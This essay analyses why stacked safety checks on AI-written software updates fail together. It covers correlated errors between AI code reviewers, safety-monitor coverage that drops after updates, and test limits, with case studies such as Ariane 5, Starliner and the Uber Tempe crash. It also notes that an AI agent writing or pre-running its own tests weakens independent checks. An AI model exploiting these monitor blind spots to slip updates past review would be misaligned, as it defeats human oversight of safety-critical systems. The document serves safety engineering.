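Some faults are harder to find than others. Any check will catch an update that stops the vehicle from starting. But if an update makes the vehicle overlook dark pallets in dim light, the code may look normal to the reviewer, and the bench may simulate only bright pallets. A fault that gets past the reviewer is therefore more likely than average to be hard to find, so the bench is also more likely to miss it.

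Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, expressed this as a formula. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the machine follows the majority of the results. Each input has a difficulty θ, the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

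joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the rate at which they fail together would equal the squared average. The actual rate is higher by the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Programs written by teams that never communicate can therefore still fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

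The same algebra applies to two checks of the same kind if θ is the chance that such a check misses a given fault. Suppose θ is 0.02 for half of the faults and 0.30 for the other half. The average miss rate is 0.16, and its square is 0.0256. The variance of θ adds 0.14² = 0.0196, so about 4.5% of the faults get past both checks.

The hard half accounts for 94% of the faults that the first check misses. The second check therefore misses 28% of the faults that reach it, rather than 16%, and a third would miss 30% of what remains. Each further check of the same kind removes only about 70% of the remaining faults, because almost all of them are hard for every such check.

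A different kind of check may tend to miss different faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give the formula for this case in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, with the covariance of the two checks' difficulties replacing the variance. The covariance can be negative, in which case both checks miss the same fault less often than they would if they were independent. In the table, every check has an average miss rate of 16%.

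| Second check | Missed by both, per 1,000 unsafe updates |
|---|---|
| Finds the same faults hard as the first check | 45 |
| Finds all faults equally hard | 26 |
| Finds the first check's hard faults easy, and its easy ones hard | 6 |

These second checks have the same average miss rate, so a company that compared them only by that rate would not see that one lets through seven times as many unsafe updates as another.

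### Separate programs with the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a 1984 test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

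The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. The researchers' statistics imply that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180°, as well as when it is 0°. Knight and Leveson did not attribute the shared faults to the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. The shared mistakes also occurred across the two universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

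In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages and got 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance tests. Of those, 27 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

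Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. If the points lie almost in a line, the diameter of the smallest circle around them is the distance between the outer two. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger. The agents made this mistake in all three languages. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like an ordinary geometry error, so a clearer specification might not have prevented it.

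Majority voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group on 419. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program, but not against a mistake shared by most of the group. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure per million inputs.

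*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully solved problems from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

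### A second AI reviewer

A company might respond by asking a second language model to review each update. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two reasons why a second model may make the same error:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With the opening example's rates of 10% and 20%, a correlation of one third raises the joint miss rate from 2% to 6%, or from one missed unsafe update to three.

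The researchers had 15 models judge the same true and false claims. Pairing models from different families, such as two developers' product lines, reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when verdicts were read from the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when verdicts were read another way. The formula shows why. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their correlation is 0.36, 9.8% of faults get past both. If the company replaces one with a model from another family that misses 25%, and the correlation falls to 0.26, 9.5% still get past both, because the new model's higher miss rate cancels most of the benefit of the lower correlation.

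Planting known errors lets researchers measure directly how often a second reviewer misses what the first missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, documentation and presentation scripts. A fresh session of the model that had written the pieces found 56 errors, a model from another developer found 64, and both missed 65. The second reviewer therefore missed 69% of the errors the first had missed, compared with 57% of all the errors. An automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the exact rates are uncertain. Newer models would probably find more of the errors.

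Adding the second developer's model still helped. Together the two models found 85 errors, while two reviews by the original model found 64. Part of that gain probably came from the second model being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model. On the 145 errors that allow the comparison, two reviews by the second model found 76 and the two models together found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Like Gorbett and colleagues' results, this suggests choosing the second AI reviewer primarily for its accuracy.

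Better models may also share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in two large collections of test results, pairs of accurate models were more likely than weaker pairs to give the same wrong answer. A company that upgrades both reviewers should therefore expect fewer misses in total, but not assume that the second will catch the same share of the first one's misses as before.

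Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem either. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same maths questions, and all of them were wrong on 5.2%. Voting cannot correct these errors, because no model has the right answer. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about 2%, so even a careful study of pairs can underestimate how often all the models fail together. However, the 5.2% is just 17 questions, so a few mistakes in the answer key or the grading would change it noticeably.

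Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. When the models gave their verdicts as text, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the set-up. It cannot expose the rest, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

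A hardware-in-the-loop bench tends to miss different faults than an AI reviewer does because it measures what the controller does, including any delay, instead of judging the code. Bansal and colleagues make the same argument for machines in operation, where different algorithms or sensors share fewer failures than copies of one program. If the first check misses a timing fault, the bench is probably far less likely to miss it too than a second AI reviewer is.

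The bench's conditional miss rate is close to 100% for a dark pallet that the simulation does not contain, and a second AI reviewer might do better by asking why the test is missing. The overall rate therefore depends on which faults the first reviewer tends to miss. If 70% of those are timing faults, of which the bench misses 5%, and 30% are perception faults, of which it misses 90%, the bench misses about 31% in total. If the AI agent gets better at spotting slow code, perception faults will make up a larger share of what it misses, and the bench's conditional miss rate will rise even though the bench is unchanged.

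The bench loses much of its advantage if the AI agent writes the tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which language models wrote tests that reflected their own typical errors and neglected the mistakes human programmers make.

### A simple check that may be perfect

A fixed rule can get around the problem of difficulty if it is simple enough. Littlewood and Rushby developed this argument for systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B is an example. Its main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. Its second channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly claim that its design has no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

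For the warehouse vehicle, channel A could be the learned driving software and channel B a braking rule with its own laser scanner. Let p_A be the probability that A fails when it meets an obstacle, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one obstacle for which it would fail. The bound takes three steps:

1. The vehicle can hit the obstacle only if A fails and B is imperfect.
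2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A fails.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design, so it does not make A any more likely to fail on this particular obstacle. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

P(collision) ≤ p_A × p_B

The third step does not hold for two ordinary channels. If A fails on a dark pallet, that pallet is probably difficult, so B is more likely to fail on it too. But B is perfect only if it would never fail on any obstacle, so whether it is perfect does not depend on how difficult this one is.

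Suppose A fails once in 1,000 emergency stops, and engineers put the chance of a flaw in B at 5%. The bound is then 0.00005, or one collision in 20,000 emergency stops. This is an average over two cases. If the fleet makes 200 emergency stops a day, there is a 95% chance that B prevents every collision and a 5% chance that the fleet has up to one collision every five days. All 50 vehicles use the same rule, so a flaw in it affects all of them.

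The bound depends on several conditions:

- **The safety requirement is right.** A proof that the code matches its specification is not enough, because the specification may omit a danger.
- **The whole channel is perfect, including its sensor.** A braking rule that uses distances from the AI agent's perception software does not qualify, however simple its formula is.
- **The channels share nothing that could make both fail.** A common power supply would break this condition.
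- **Assessors can justify the two probabilities.** Tests can provide evidence for p_A, but p_B is largely a matter of expert judgement, supported by proofs, analysis and tests.

Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability, C, to cover remaining doubts about shared causes, so the bound becomes C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 0.00001 as a plausible, cautious value for C, in line with a limit for British nuclear systems. With that value, the example gives one collision in about 17,000 stops. A warehouse company would need good evidence to justify a value that small. If it can only justify C = 0.001, shared causes account for 95% of the total, and improving the braking rule would barely reduce the total.

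The weakest point is probably p_B, since no experiment can show a 5% chance of imperfection. But a single dangerous failure in a test is enough to show that B is not perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" second channel.

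The argument does not apply to a second AI reviewer, because a language model is far too complex for anyone to claim that it is perfect. Nor does it apply to a hardware-in-the-loop bench, because the bench runs only a sample of the situations a vehicle may meet.

### When the AI improves, its monitor may catch less

Many braking rules and safety monitors are imperfect, so engineers estimate their coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which they prevent an accident. Using a driving simulator, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a coverage figure measured before an update to the AI can be wrong afterwards.

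In one study, researchers saved a neural network at several stages of its training and had each version drive the same routes until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed every crash with a safety monitor that used a separate laser scanner and could brake during the last two seconds before the crash. Some further training made the monitor less effective. In some cases, the network crashed less often without the monitor, but the vehicle became less safe with the two combined.

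An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The monitor on a warehouse vehicle prevents 99% of collisions with pallets on the floor but only 20% of collisions with raised forks, which are mostly above its scanner's view. The table gives the figures per million trips.

| Driving software | Dangerous situations: pallets | Dangerous situations: raised forks | Coverage | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
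| Old version | 90 | 10 | 91% | 8.9 |
| Update that improves only on pallets | 10 | 10 | 60% | 8.1 |
| Update that also gets slightly worse on forks | 10 | 12 | 56% | 9.7 |

The last version gets into 78% fewer dangerous situations than the old one, but the vehicle has 9% more collisions. A test of the driving software alone would show only the improvement. If the company had reused the old coverage of 91%, it would have predicted 2.0 collisions instead of 9.7.

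This seems to conflict with Hobbs and colleagues' claim that runtime assurance lets engineers change the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. Both can be right. A proof that covers every pallet above a certain height holds for any driving software. Coverage, however, is an average over situations, including those outside the proof, so it changes when the software gets into a different mix of them. Terrosi and colleagues used a simple simulated car with a network they describe as immature, so their study shows that the effect exists but not how common it is on real vehicles.

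Testing can have the same effect before release. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes individual programs more reliable but may make them less diverse. Similarly, if the AI agent runs the bench tests while it works and fixes every failure, the remaining faults are those the tests don't reveal. Running the same tests again at the release gate confirms that the agent has done this but will find few new faults. For the release decision, the company needs some scenarios that the agent has never run.

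### How much can testing prove?

Testing alone cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate in a reasonable time. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a team needs a failure-free test long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one failure per million hours, this is about three million hours. Twenty benches running continuously provide 175,200 hours a year, so the test would take 17 years. One failure during the test would extend it to about 27 years. Faster computers wouldn't shorten the test, because a hardware-in-the-loop bench has to run in real time.

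Skipping the uneventful hours reduces the testing needed. Suppose a vehicle makes an emergency stop once every five hours. One failure per million hours then means one failure in 200,000 emergency stops. Demonstrating that rate takes about 600,000 failure-free runs, which 20 benches can complete in about 250 days at 12 minutes per run. Littlewood and Rushby consider such tests feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands, which here are emergency stops. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 runs, or 12 to 13 days on the same benches, and corresponds to one failure in 50,000 hours for this vehicle.

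The saving depends on the runs being a random sample of the emergencies that vehicles really meet, and on the test recognising every failure. If 1% of real emergencies involve dark pallets and the simulation has none, even 600,000 successful runs provide no evidence about how vehicles handle that 1%.

Testing two checks separately and multiplying their miss rates is quicker than testing them together, but it is valid only if the checks fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's programs did not. About 3,000 successful runs are enough to show that a check misses fewer than one fault in 1,000. Two such checks would together miss fewer than one in a million if they failed independently, but confirming that joint rate directly would take about three million runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments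 cannot justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable software.

Updates make the problem worse because, strictly, test results are statistical evidence only about the version tested. If the warehouse company releases an update every month, its 20 benches can run each version for a combined total of about 14,600 hours. A month without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the version fails less than once every 4,900 hours. With 50 vehicles working 20 hours a day, the fleet could still have a failure about every five days.

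## When have both checks failed, or been missing?

More test hours do not help if the bench never simulates the dangerous condition. The warehouse bench simulates a vehicle that brakes at 3 m/s² on every floor, and the engineers used the same figure to calculate the speed cap of 2.9 m/s. On a wet floor the real vehicle brakes at only 2 m/s².

| | Dry floor, as both checks assume | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
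| Speed | 2.9 m/s | 2.9 m/s |
| Distance in 0.2 s of reaction time | 0.58 m | 0.58 m |
| Braking distance | 1.40 m | 2.10 m |
| Stopping distance | 1.98 m | 2.68 m |
| Margin for a pallet 2.0 m away | +0.02 m | −0.68 m |

The vehicle passes the bench test and obeys the speed cap, but it needs about 0.7 m more stopping distance than it has and hits the pallet at 1.7 m/s, a brisk walking pace. This can happen even if the AI agent that wrote the update made no mistake. A braking test on a real wet floor would expose the error, and the engineers could then lower the cap to 2.4 m/s, a speed from which the vehicle stops in 1.92 m.

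Similar gaps have caused or contributed to failures in a rocket, a self-driving test car, a spacecraft, a hybrid car and an airliner. Only the test car's failure involved a learned component. The other four cases involved conventional software, so they are evidence about the checks and not about AI. Nobody was trying to bypass the checks in any of the five cases.

### Two computers with the same fault

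The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the official inquiry board's findings. The rocket had two units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which was useful on Ariane 4 but served no purpose on Ariane 5.

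Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as its predecessor. A number related to that speed became too large for the software to convert to an integer. Engineers had earlier found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four but left this one and two others unprotected, because they believed the values would stay within bounds and wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%.

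A fixed rule then made matters worse by requiring the unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 s later for the same reason. The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

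The tests could have caught this. Engineers tested the units thoroughly in isolation, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' requirements. The engineers also ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight with much of the real equipment connected, but they replaced both measuring units with software models.

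The team originally planned to connect the real units and feed them simulated signals. It dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the units had already passed their own tests and partly because the bench could not produce precise enough signals. The bench also ran in 6 ms steps, while the units ran in 1 ms steps. Lions accepts these arguments as technically valid but concludes that a less precise test with the real equipment would have been better than none. Engineers could have checked precision separately, by calculation.

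There is good evidence that the missing test would have caught the fault. After the accident, engineers ran the units' software in a simulation with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

### A test that ended too soon

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first orbital flight in December 2019, without a crew. It was supposed to dock with the International Space Station. According to SpaceNews, the capsule set its mission clock from the rocket's computer too early in the countdown, so the clock was off by 11 hours. When the capsule separated from the rocket, its software skipped the engine burn that should have put it into orbit, because the clock showed that the time for the burn had long passed. Controllers on the ground commanded the burn themselves, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station.

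Boeing had done a hardware-in-the-loop test of this part of the flight. Aerospace America reports that Boeing sent electronics boxes loaded with the flight software to the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, for a joint simulation of the launch. The simulation stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket, and the missed burn was due later, about half an hour after lift-off. A slightly longer run would have revealed the fault, as Boeing's programme manager John Mulholland acknowledged in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*.

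Mulholland said the team had tested the mission in pieces because one run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Splitting a long test is reasonable unless an error in one piece takes effect in another. If engineers start the second piece with a correct clock, they can't discover that the first piece leaves it wrong. A warehouse company would have the same problem if it tested charging and driving separately and the vehicle came off the charger with the wrong position in memory.

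No fixed rule stopped the capsule from acting on the wrong clock either. A rule comparing the clock with the moment of separation could have caught the 11-hour error without a 25-hour test. That rule is much easier to think of now than it was before the flight, when the team did not regard the clock as important.

The clock fault led Boeing to review other parts of the software during the flight, and it found a second fault. After the capsule drops its service module, the module fires thrusters to move away. The thruster controller needs one map of thrusters and valves while the two are joined and another after they separate, but the documents defining its connections listed only the first. With the wrong map, the module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

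The team had tested that sequence before launch on an emulator because the real controller was in New Mexico for a thruster test. The emulator also lacked the correct map. By the time of the flight the real controller was back in the laboratory, so engineers reran the sequence on it, confirmed the fault and sent a correction about three hours before landing.

This is one of the clearest published examples of real hardware exposing a problem that an emulator had hidden. But the engineers were already looking for problems by then, and they knew where to look partly because of the review, so the discovery wasn't due to the hardware test alone.

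The joint NASA and Boeing review made 80 recommendations. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that 21 of them concern testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight. According to BGR, that test should use as much flight hardware as is available.

The rest of the spacecraft remained unreliable even after the software tests improved. In 2024, propulsion problems extended Starliner's first crewed flight to 93 days, from a planned 8 to 14, and NASA brought the capsule home without its astronauts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures and gaps in qualification testing among the causes.

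### A car with its emergency braking switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

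| Time before impact | Speed | What the driving software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Returned to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Predicted a collision and held back braking for one second |
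| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The human operator took the wheel 0.02 s before impact and braked only after it.

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it often treated her as a new, stationary object while she was walking across the road. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only after consistently tracking that person as a pedestrian, which it never did here. Uber's software was not designed to handle this hazard properly, although the company knew about it and trained its operators for people crossing mid-block. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

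The car followed its fixed constraints, staying on a mapped route and within Uber's 45 mph limit. Other fixed rules kept it from braking. The software could not brake harder than 7 m/s² or increase its braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, it waited one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over. If the collision was still unavoidable within those limits, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

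At 5 m/s² per second, braking takes 1.4 s to build from zero to 7 m/s², but only 1.2 s remained when the software predicted the collision. Even without the pause, the car would have reached its full permitted braking at about the moment of impact, if at all. Uber had introduced the pause to prevent needless hard stops, which can also be dangerous, but in this case that deterministic rule blocked the safe action.

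The car, a Volvo XC90, also had factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which Uber's installation switched off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was designed to work. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, then reproduced the crash on a closed track with the same car model at the speed of the original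 crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. So the factory system would probably have made the crash less severe, and might well have prevented it.

Uber relied instead on the operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn.

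After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. This resolved both technical objections to the factory braking, which now stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber also phased out the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms. By then its cars drove no faster than 25 mph, so this is only weak evidence about what would happen at 45 mph.

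### Updates that made working machines worse

A release can also put a fault into thousands of machines that were working well. A wireless update on 10 October 2025 caused some Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids to lose drive power. Particle.news' *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wrangler 4xe PHEVs After OTA Update Causes Power Loss* describes disrupted communication between the unit that connects the car to the mobile network and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could then reset and cut the power without warning.

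The official filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (NHTSA, 2025), covers 24,238 vehicles and identifies the communication unit's software as the faulty component. Its chronology begins on 14 October, when NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, told the manufacturer that it had received more than 200 complaints. The chronology therefore doesn't show which tests the update had passed, or whether any fixed rule should have kept a communication fault from stopping the drive.

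A staged release would probably have limited the damage. Two hundred complaints from 24,238 vehicles is about one per 120 vehicles. If the manufacturer had first updated 500 vehicles and complaints had come in at the same rate, it could have expected about four, with a less than 2% chance of receiving none. Data from the vehicles would have been a better signal, since many drivers who lose power never complain to a regulator.

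Bombarda and colleagues mention the Jeep update as an example of why wireless updates are hard to test. Owners may install some updates and decline others, and a modern vehicle can have 70 to 150 control units. If only ten units could each have the old or the new software, there would be 1,024 combinations, and running one 12-minute bench test on each would take eight and a half days. A fault in how two units communicate may not appear when engineers test either unit alone.

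Also in October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark dropped its nose without a command from the pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) reports that the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Airbus found that intense solar radiation may corrupt data the flight controls need, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). The suspected computer, the ELAC, controls the surfaces that raise or lower the nose and roll the aircraft.

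In an emergency directive issued on 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) called a malfunction of this computer a "possible contributing factor", so the explanation was still provisional. The worst case EASA considered was an elevator movement strong enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits, according to the copy of its reasoning in *EASA Emergency Airworthiness Directive A320* (2025).

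EASA's *AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025) lists the newer version, L104, as affected and the earlier L103+ as serviceable. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) indicates that the company had introduced L104 as a safety improvement. Airlines could restore the earlier software on newer aircraft in a few hours at most, but some older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025).

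A bench on the ground receives much less of this radiation than an aircraft at cruising altitude. It can reveal the problem only if engineers corrupt the data on purpose, as Yuan and Kurdahi did when they flipped bits in a processor running driving software. EASA's stated reasons do not cover how Airbus tested L104, so a missing test is only a possible explanation.

Responsibility for the computer was also divided. Thales, which manufactures it, said the function in question depended on software outside its responsibility (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). When two companies share responsibility for a computer this way, one of them has to test the computer and its software together with corrupted data.

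In this case, unlike the others, one layer worked. The autopilot stayed engaged and kept the loss of altitude small, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The autopilot is an ordinary controller rather than a fixed limit, and one successful correction does not show that it could handle the worst case.

### When the fallback is dangerous

Runtime assurance relies on a safe state that the machine can always reach. In several of these cases, the state the machine reached was dangerous.

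Ariane's rule to shut down a unit after an error suited the failures its designers had in mind. If a component breaks in one unit, shutting that unit down stops it from sending bad data and lets the backup take over. But a design error shared by both units leaves no working backup, so the board recommended that such sensors never stop sending their best estimate.

That advice suited the rocket, because the calculation that failed had no purpose after lift-off and the unit could have ignored it. The same advice would be dangerous in other machines. If the warehouse vehicle's distance sensor freezes and keeps reporting a pallet 2.0 m away, the vehicle will drive into the pallet. The sensor should instead report a fault, and the vehicle should brake. Whether old data is better than none depends on how quickly the data becomes wrong and what the machine can do without it.

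Uber relied on a human operator as its fallback. The alert sounded 0.2 s before impact, when the car was less than 4 m from the woman, which was too late for any driver to respond. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. A handover to a person works only if the warning leaves them enough time to look up and respond.

The Jeeps' loss of power was a fault, but a safety rule that cut drive power would leave the driver in much the same position. Losing power puts a car at risk on a motorway, though not in a driveway. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend that a self-driving car revert to a conservative controller if a new model behaves strangely. This is better than cutting power, as long as the conservative controller can handle the situation the car is already in.

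For the warehouse vehicle, the right fallback depends on where it is when the fault occurs.

| Situation | Danger of an immediate stop | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, level aisle | Little | Brake fully |
| Ramp | The vehicle rolls if its brakes need power | Brakes that springs close when the power fails |
| Crossing or fire exit | It blocks people or other vehicles | Creep clear under a separate controller, then stop |
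| Bend, with a tall load | The load tips over | Brake gently, from a lower speed cap |

On a ramp with a 5% slope, a vehicle with no brakes accelerates at about 0.5 m/s² if friction is small. After three seconds it has rolled 2.2 m and is moving at 1.5 m/s. A bench test that cuts the vehicle's power on a simulated level floor would record a safe stop.

The fallback therefore needs its own tests, starting from each situation in which a fault could trigger it. These tests must also cover faults in the fallback's own software and sensors. For Ariane, that would have meant testing what happens if both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. Teams can easily neglect such tests because the fallback almost never runs in normal operation.

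### Which remedies add new information?

Most of these failures had more than one cause, so the same case can appear in several rows. The last column shows whether each remedy adds information the original checks lacked or only extends the testing.

| Cause | Cases | Remedy | What the remedy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong assumption | Wet floor; Ariane's speed range | Measure the braking; check the software's limits against the new trajectory | New information about the actual machine |
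| Condition absent from the requirements | Ariane's trajectory; people crossing mid-block in Tempe; Starliner's second thruster map | Add the condition; bring outsiders into the reviews | New information, if the outsiders know something the team does not |
| Test skipped or shortened | Starliner's clock and thruster controller; Ariane's measuring units | Test the whole mission with as much real equipment as possible | More testing from the longer run; new information from the real equipment |
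| Constraint disabled because it interfered | Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe | Separate the radar frequencies; decide which command takes priority | New information from Volvo's own sensors |
| Dangerous fallback | Ariane's shutdown; Uber's pause and late alert | Keep sending the best estimate; brake even if a collision is unavoidable | Neither, because it changes what the machine does after a fault |

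The A320 case would fit either of the first two rows, depending on whether Airbus's engineers misjudged the effect of corrupted data or never considered it. The Jeep's power loss was dangerous, but the published chronology does not give enough information to place its cause in any row. In both cases, the first remedy was to return to the earlier software. A rollback adds a safeguard because the earlier version has a record in service, which bench testing cannot provide for a new version.

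More testing of the same kind is sometimes enough. The joint launch simulation for Starliner had the right hardware and would have shown the clock error if it had run longer. But a longer run on the warehouse bench would repeat the same wrong braking figure. Before asking for more tests, a release manager should find out whether the bench can reveal the hazard in question.

Adding a condition to the requirements can greatly improve how software handles one hazard, but it does nothing for hazards that nobody lists. Uber's new software could account for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and in a simulation of the crash it began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A separate braking system with its own sensors might still detect an obstacle that the main software misclassifies, even if nobody had listed that hazard. Such a system would also have helped in Tempe, whatever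 the cause of the main software's error.

New information can be easy to get. A day of measurements on a wet floor with a tape measure would be enough to correct both of the warehouse's checks. The Ariane team already had the trajectory data and had agreed not to use it. The board's first recommendation, to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, was even simpler. Removing software that a machine doesn't need takes away a source of faults without adding another check.

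Restoring a disabled constraint tends to be harder, because the team had a reason for disabling it. The release gate could treat a disabled constraint as a failed mandatory check, so that the vehicle cannot operate until someone provides an equivalent. Uber replaced Volvo's emergency braking with its own software and an operator, and the NTSB found that these did not match the full capabilities of Volvo's system.

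### Why successful blocks are hard to find

These cases show how two checks can fail, but not how often. Investigators study a rocket that explodes, whereas an engineer usually just fixes a fault that a bench test catches, and the company publishes nothing. Lions notes that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures".

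Two companies can have the same number of accidents even if one has much better checks. Suppose one company's AI agent writes 100 unsafe updates and its checks stop 97% of them, while another company's agent writes six and its checks stop half. Each company has three accidents, and an outsider who reads the accident reports finds that both checks failed in every accident.

Some near misses do become public. NASA classed the Starliner faults as a "high visibility close call", a category for events that could have become serious accidents. It used that label about 24 times between 2004 and March 2020. Even these are mostly problems that reached operation, and a fault caught on a test bench would not qualify.

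Investigations also tend to identify some causes more readily than others. An investigator can find a skipped test from a gap in the records and a disabled brake from its setting, but a wrong assumption shared by both checks leaves no trace until conditions expose it. The warehouse fleet could drive on dry floors for months, passing every bench test and logging no interventions, before a water spill in front of a pallet exposes such an assumption.

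A company can correct part of this bias in its own records. For each blocked release, it can log which check found the fault, whether the other checks would also have found it, and what the fault would have done on a real vehicle. To find out whether the other checks would have caught the fault, the company has to run the blocked version through them instead of stopping at the first failure, which takes some bench time. After a year or two, the company could use the log to identify the faults that only one check catches, which will reach the fleet if someone shortens or disables that check.

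## Can an attacker, or the tested software itself, defeat the checks?

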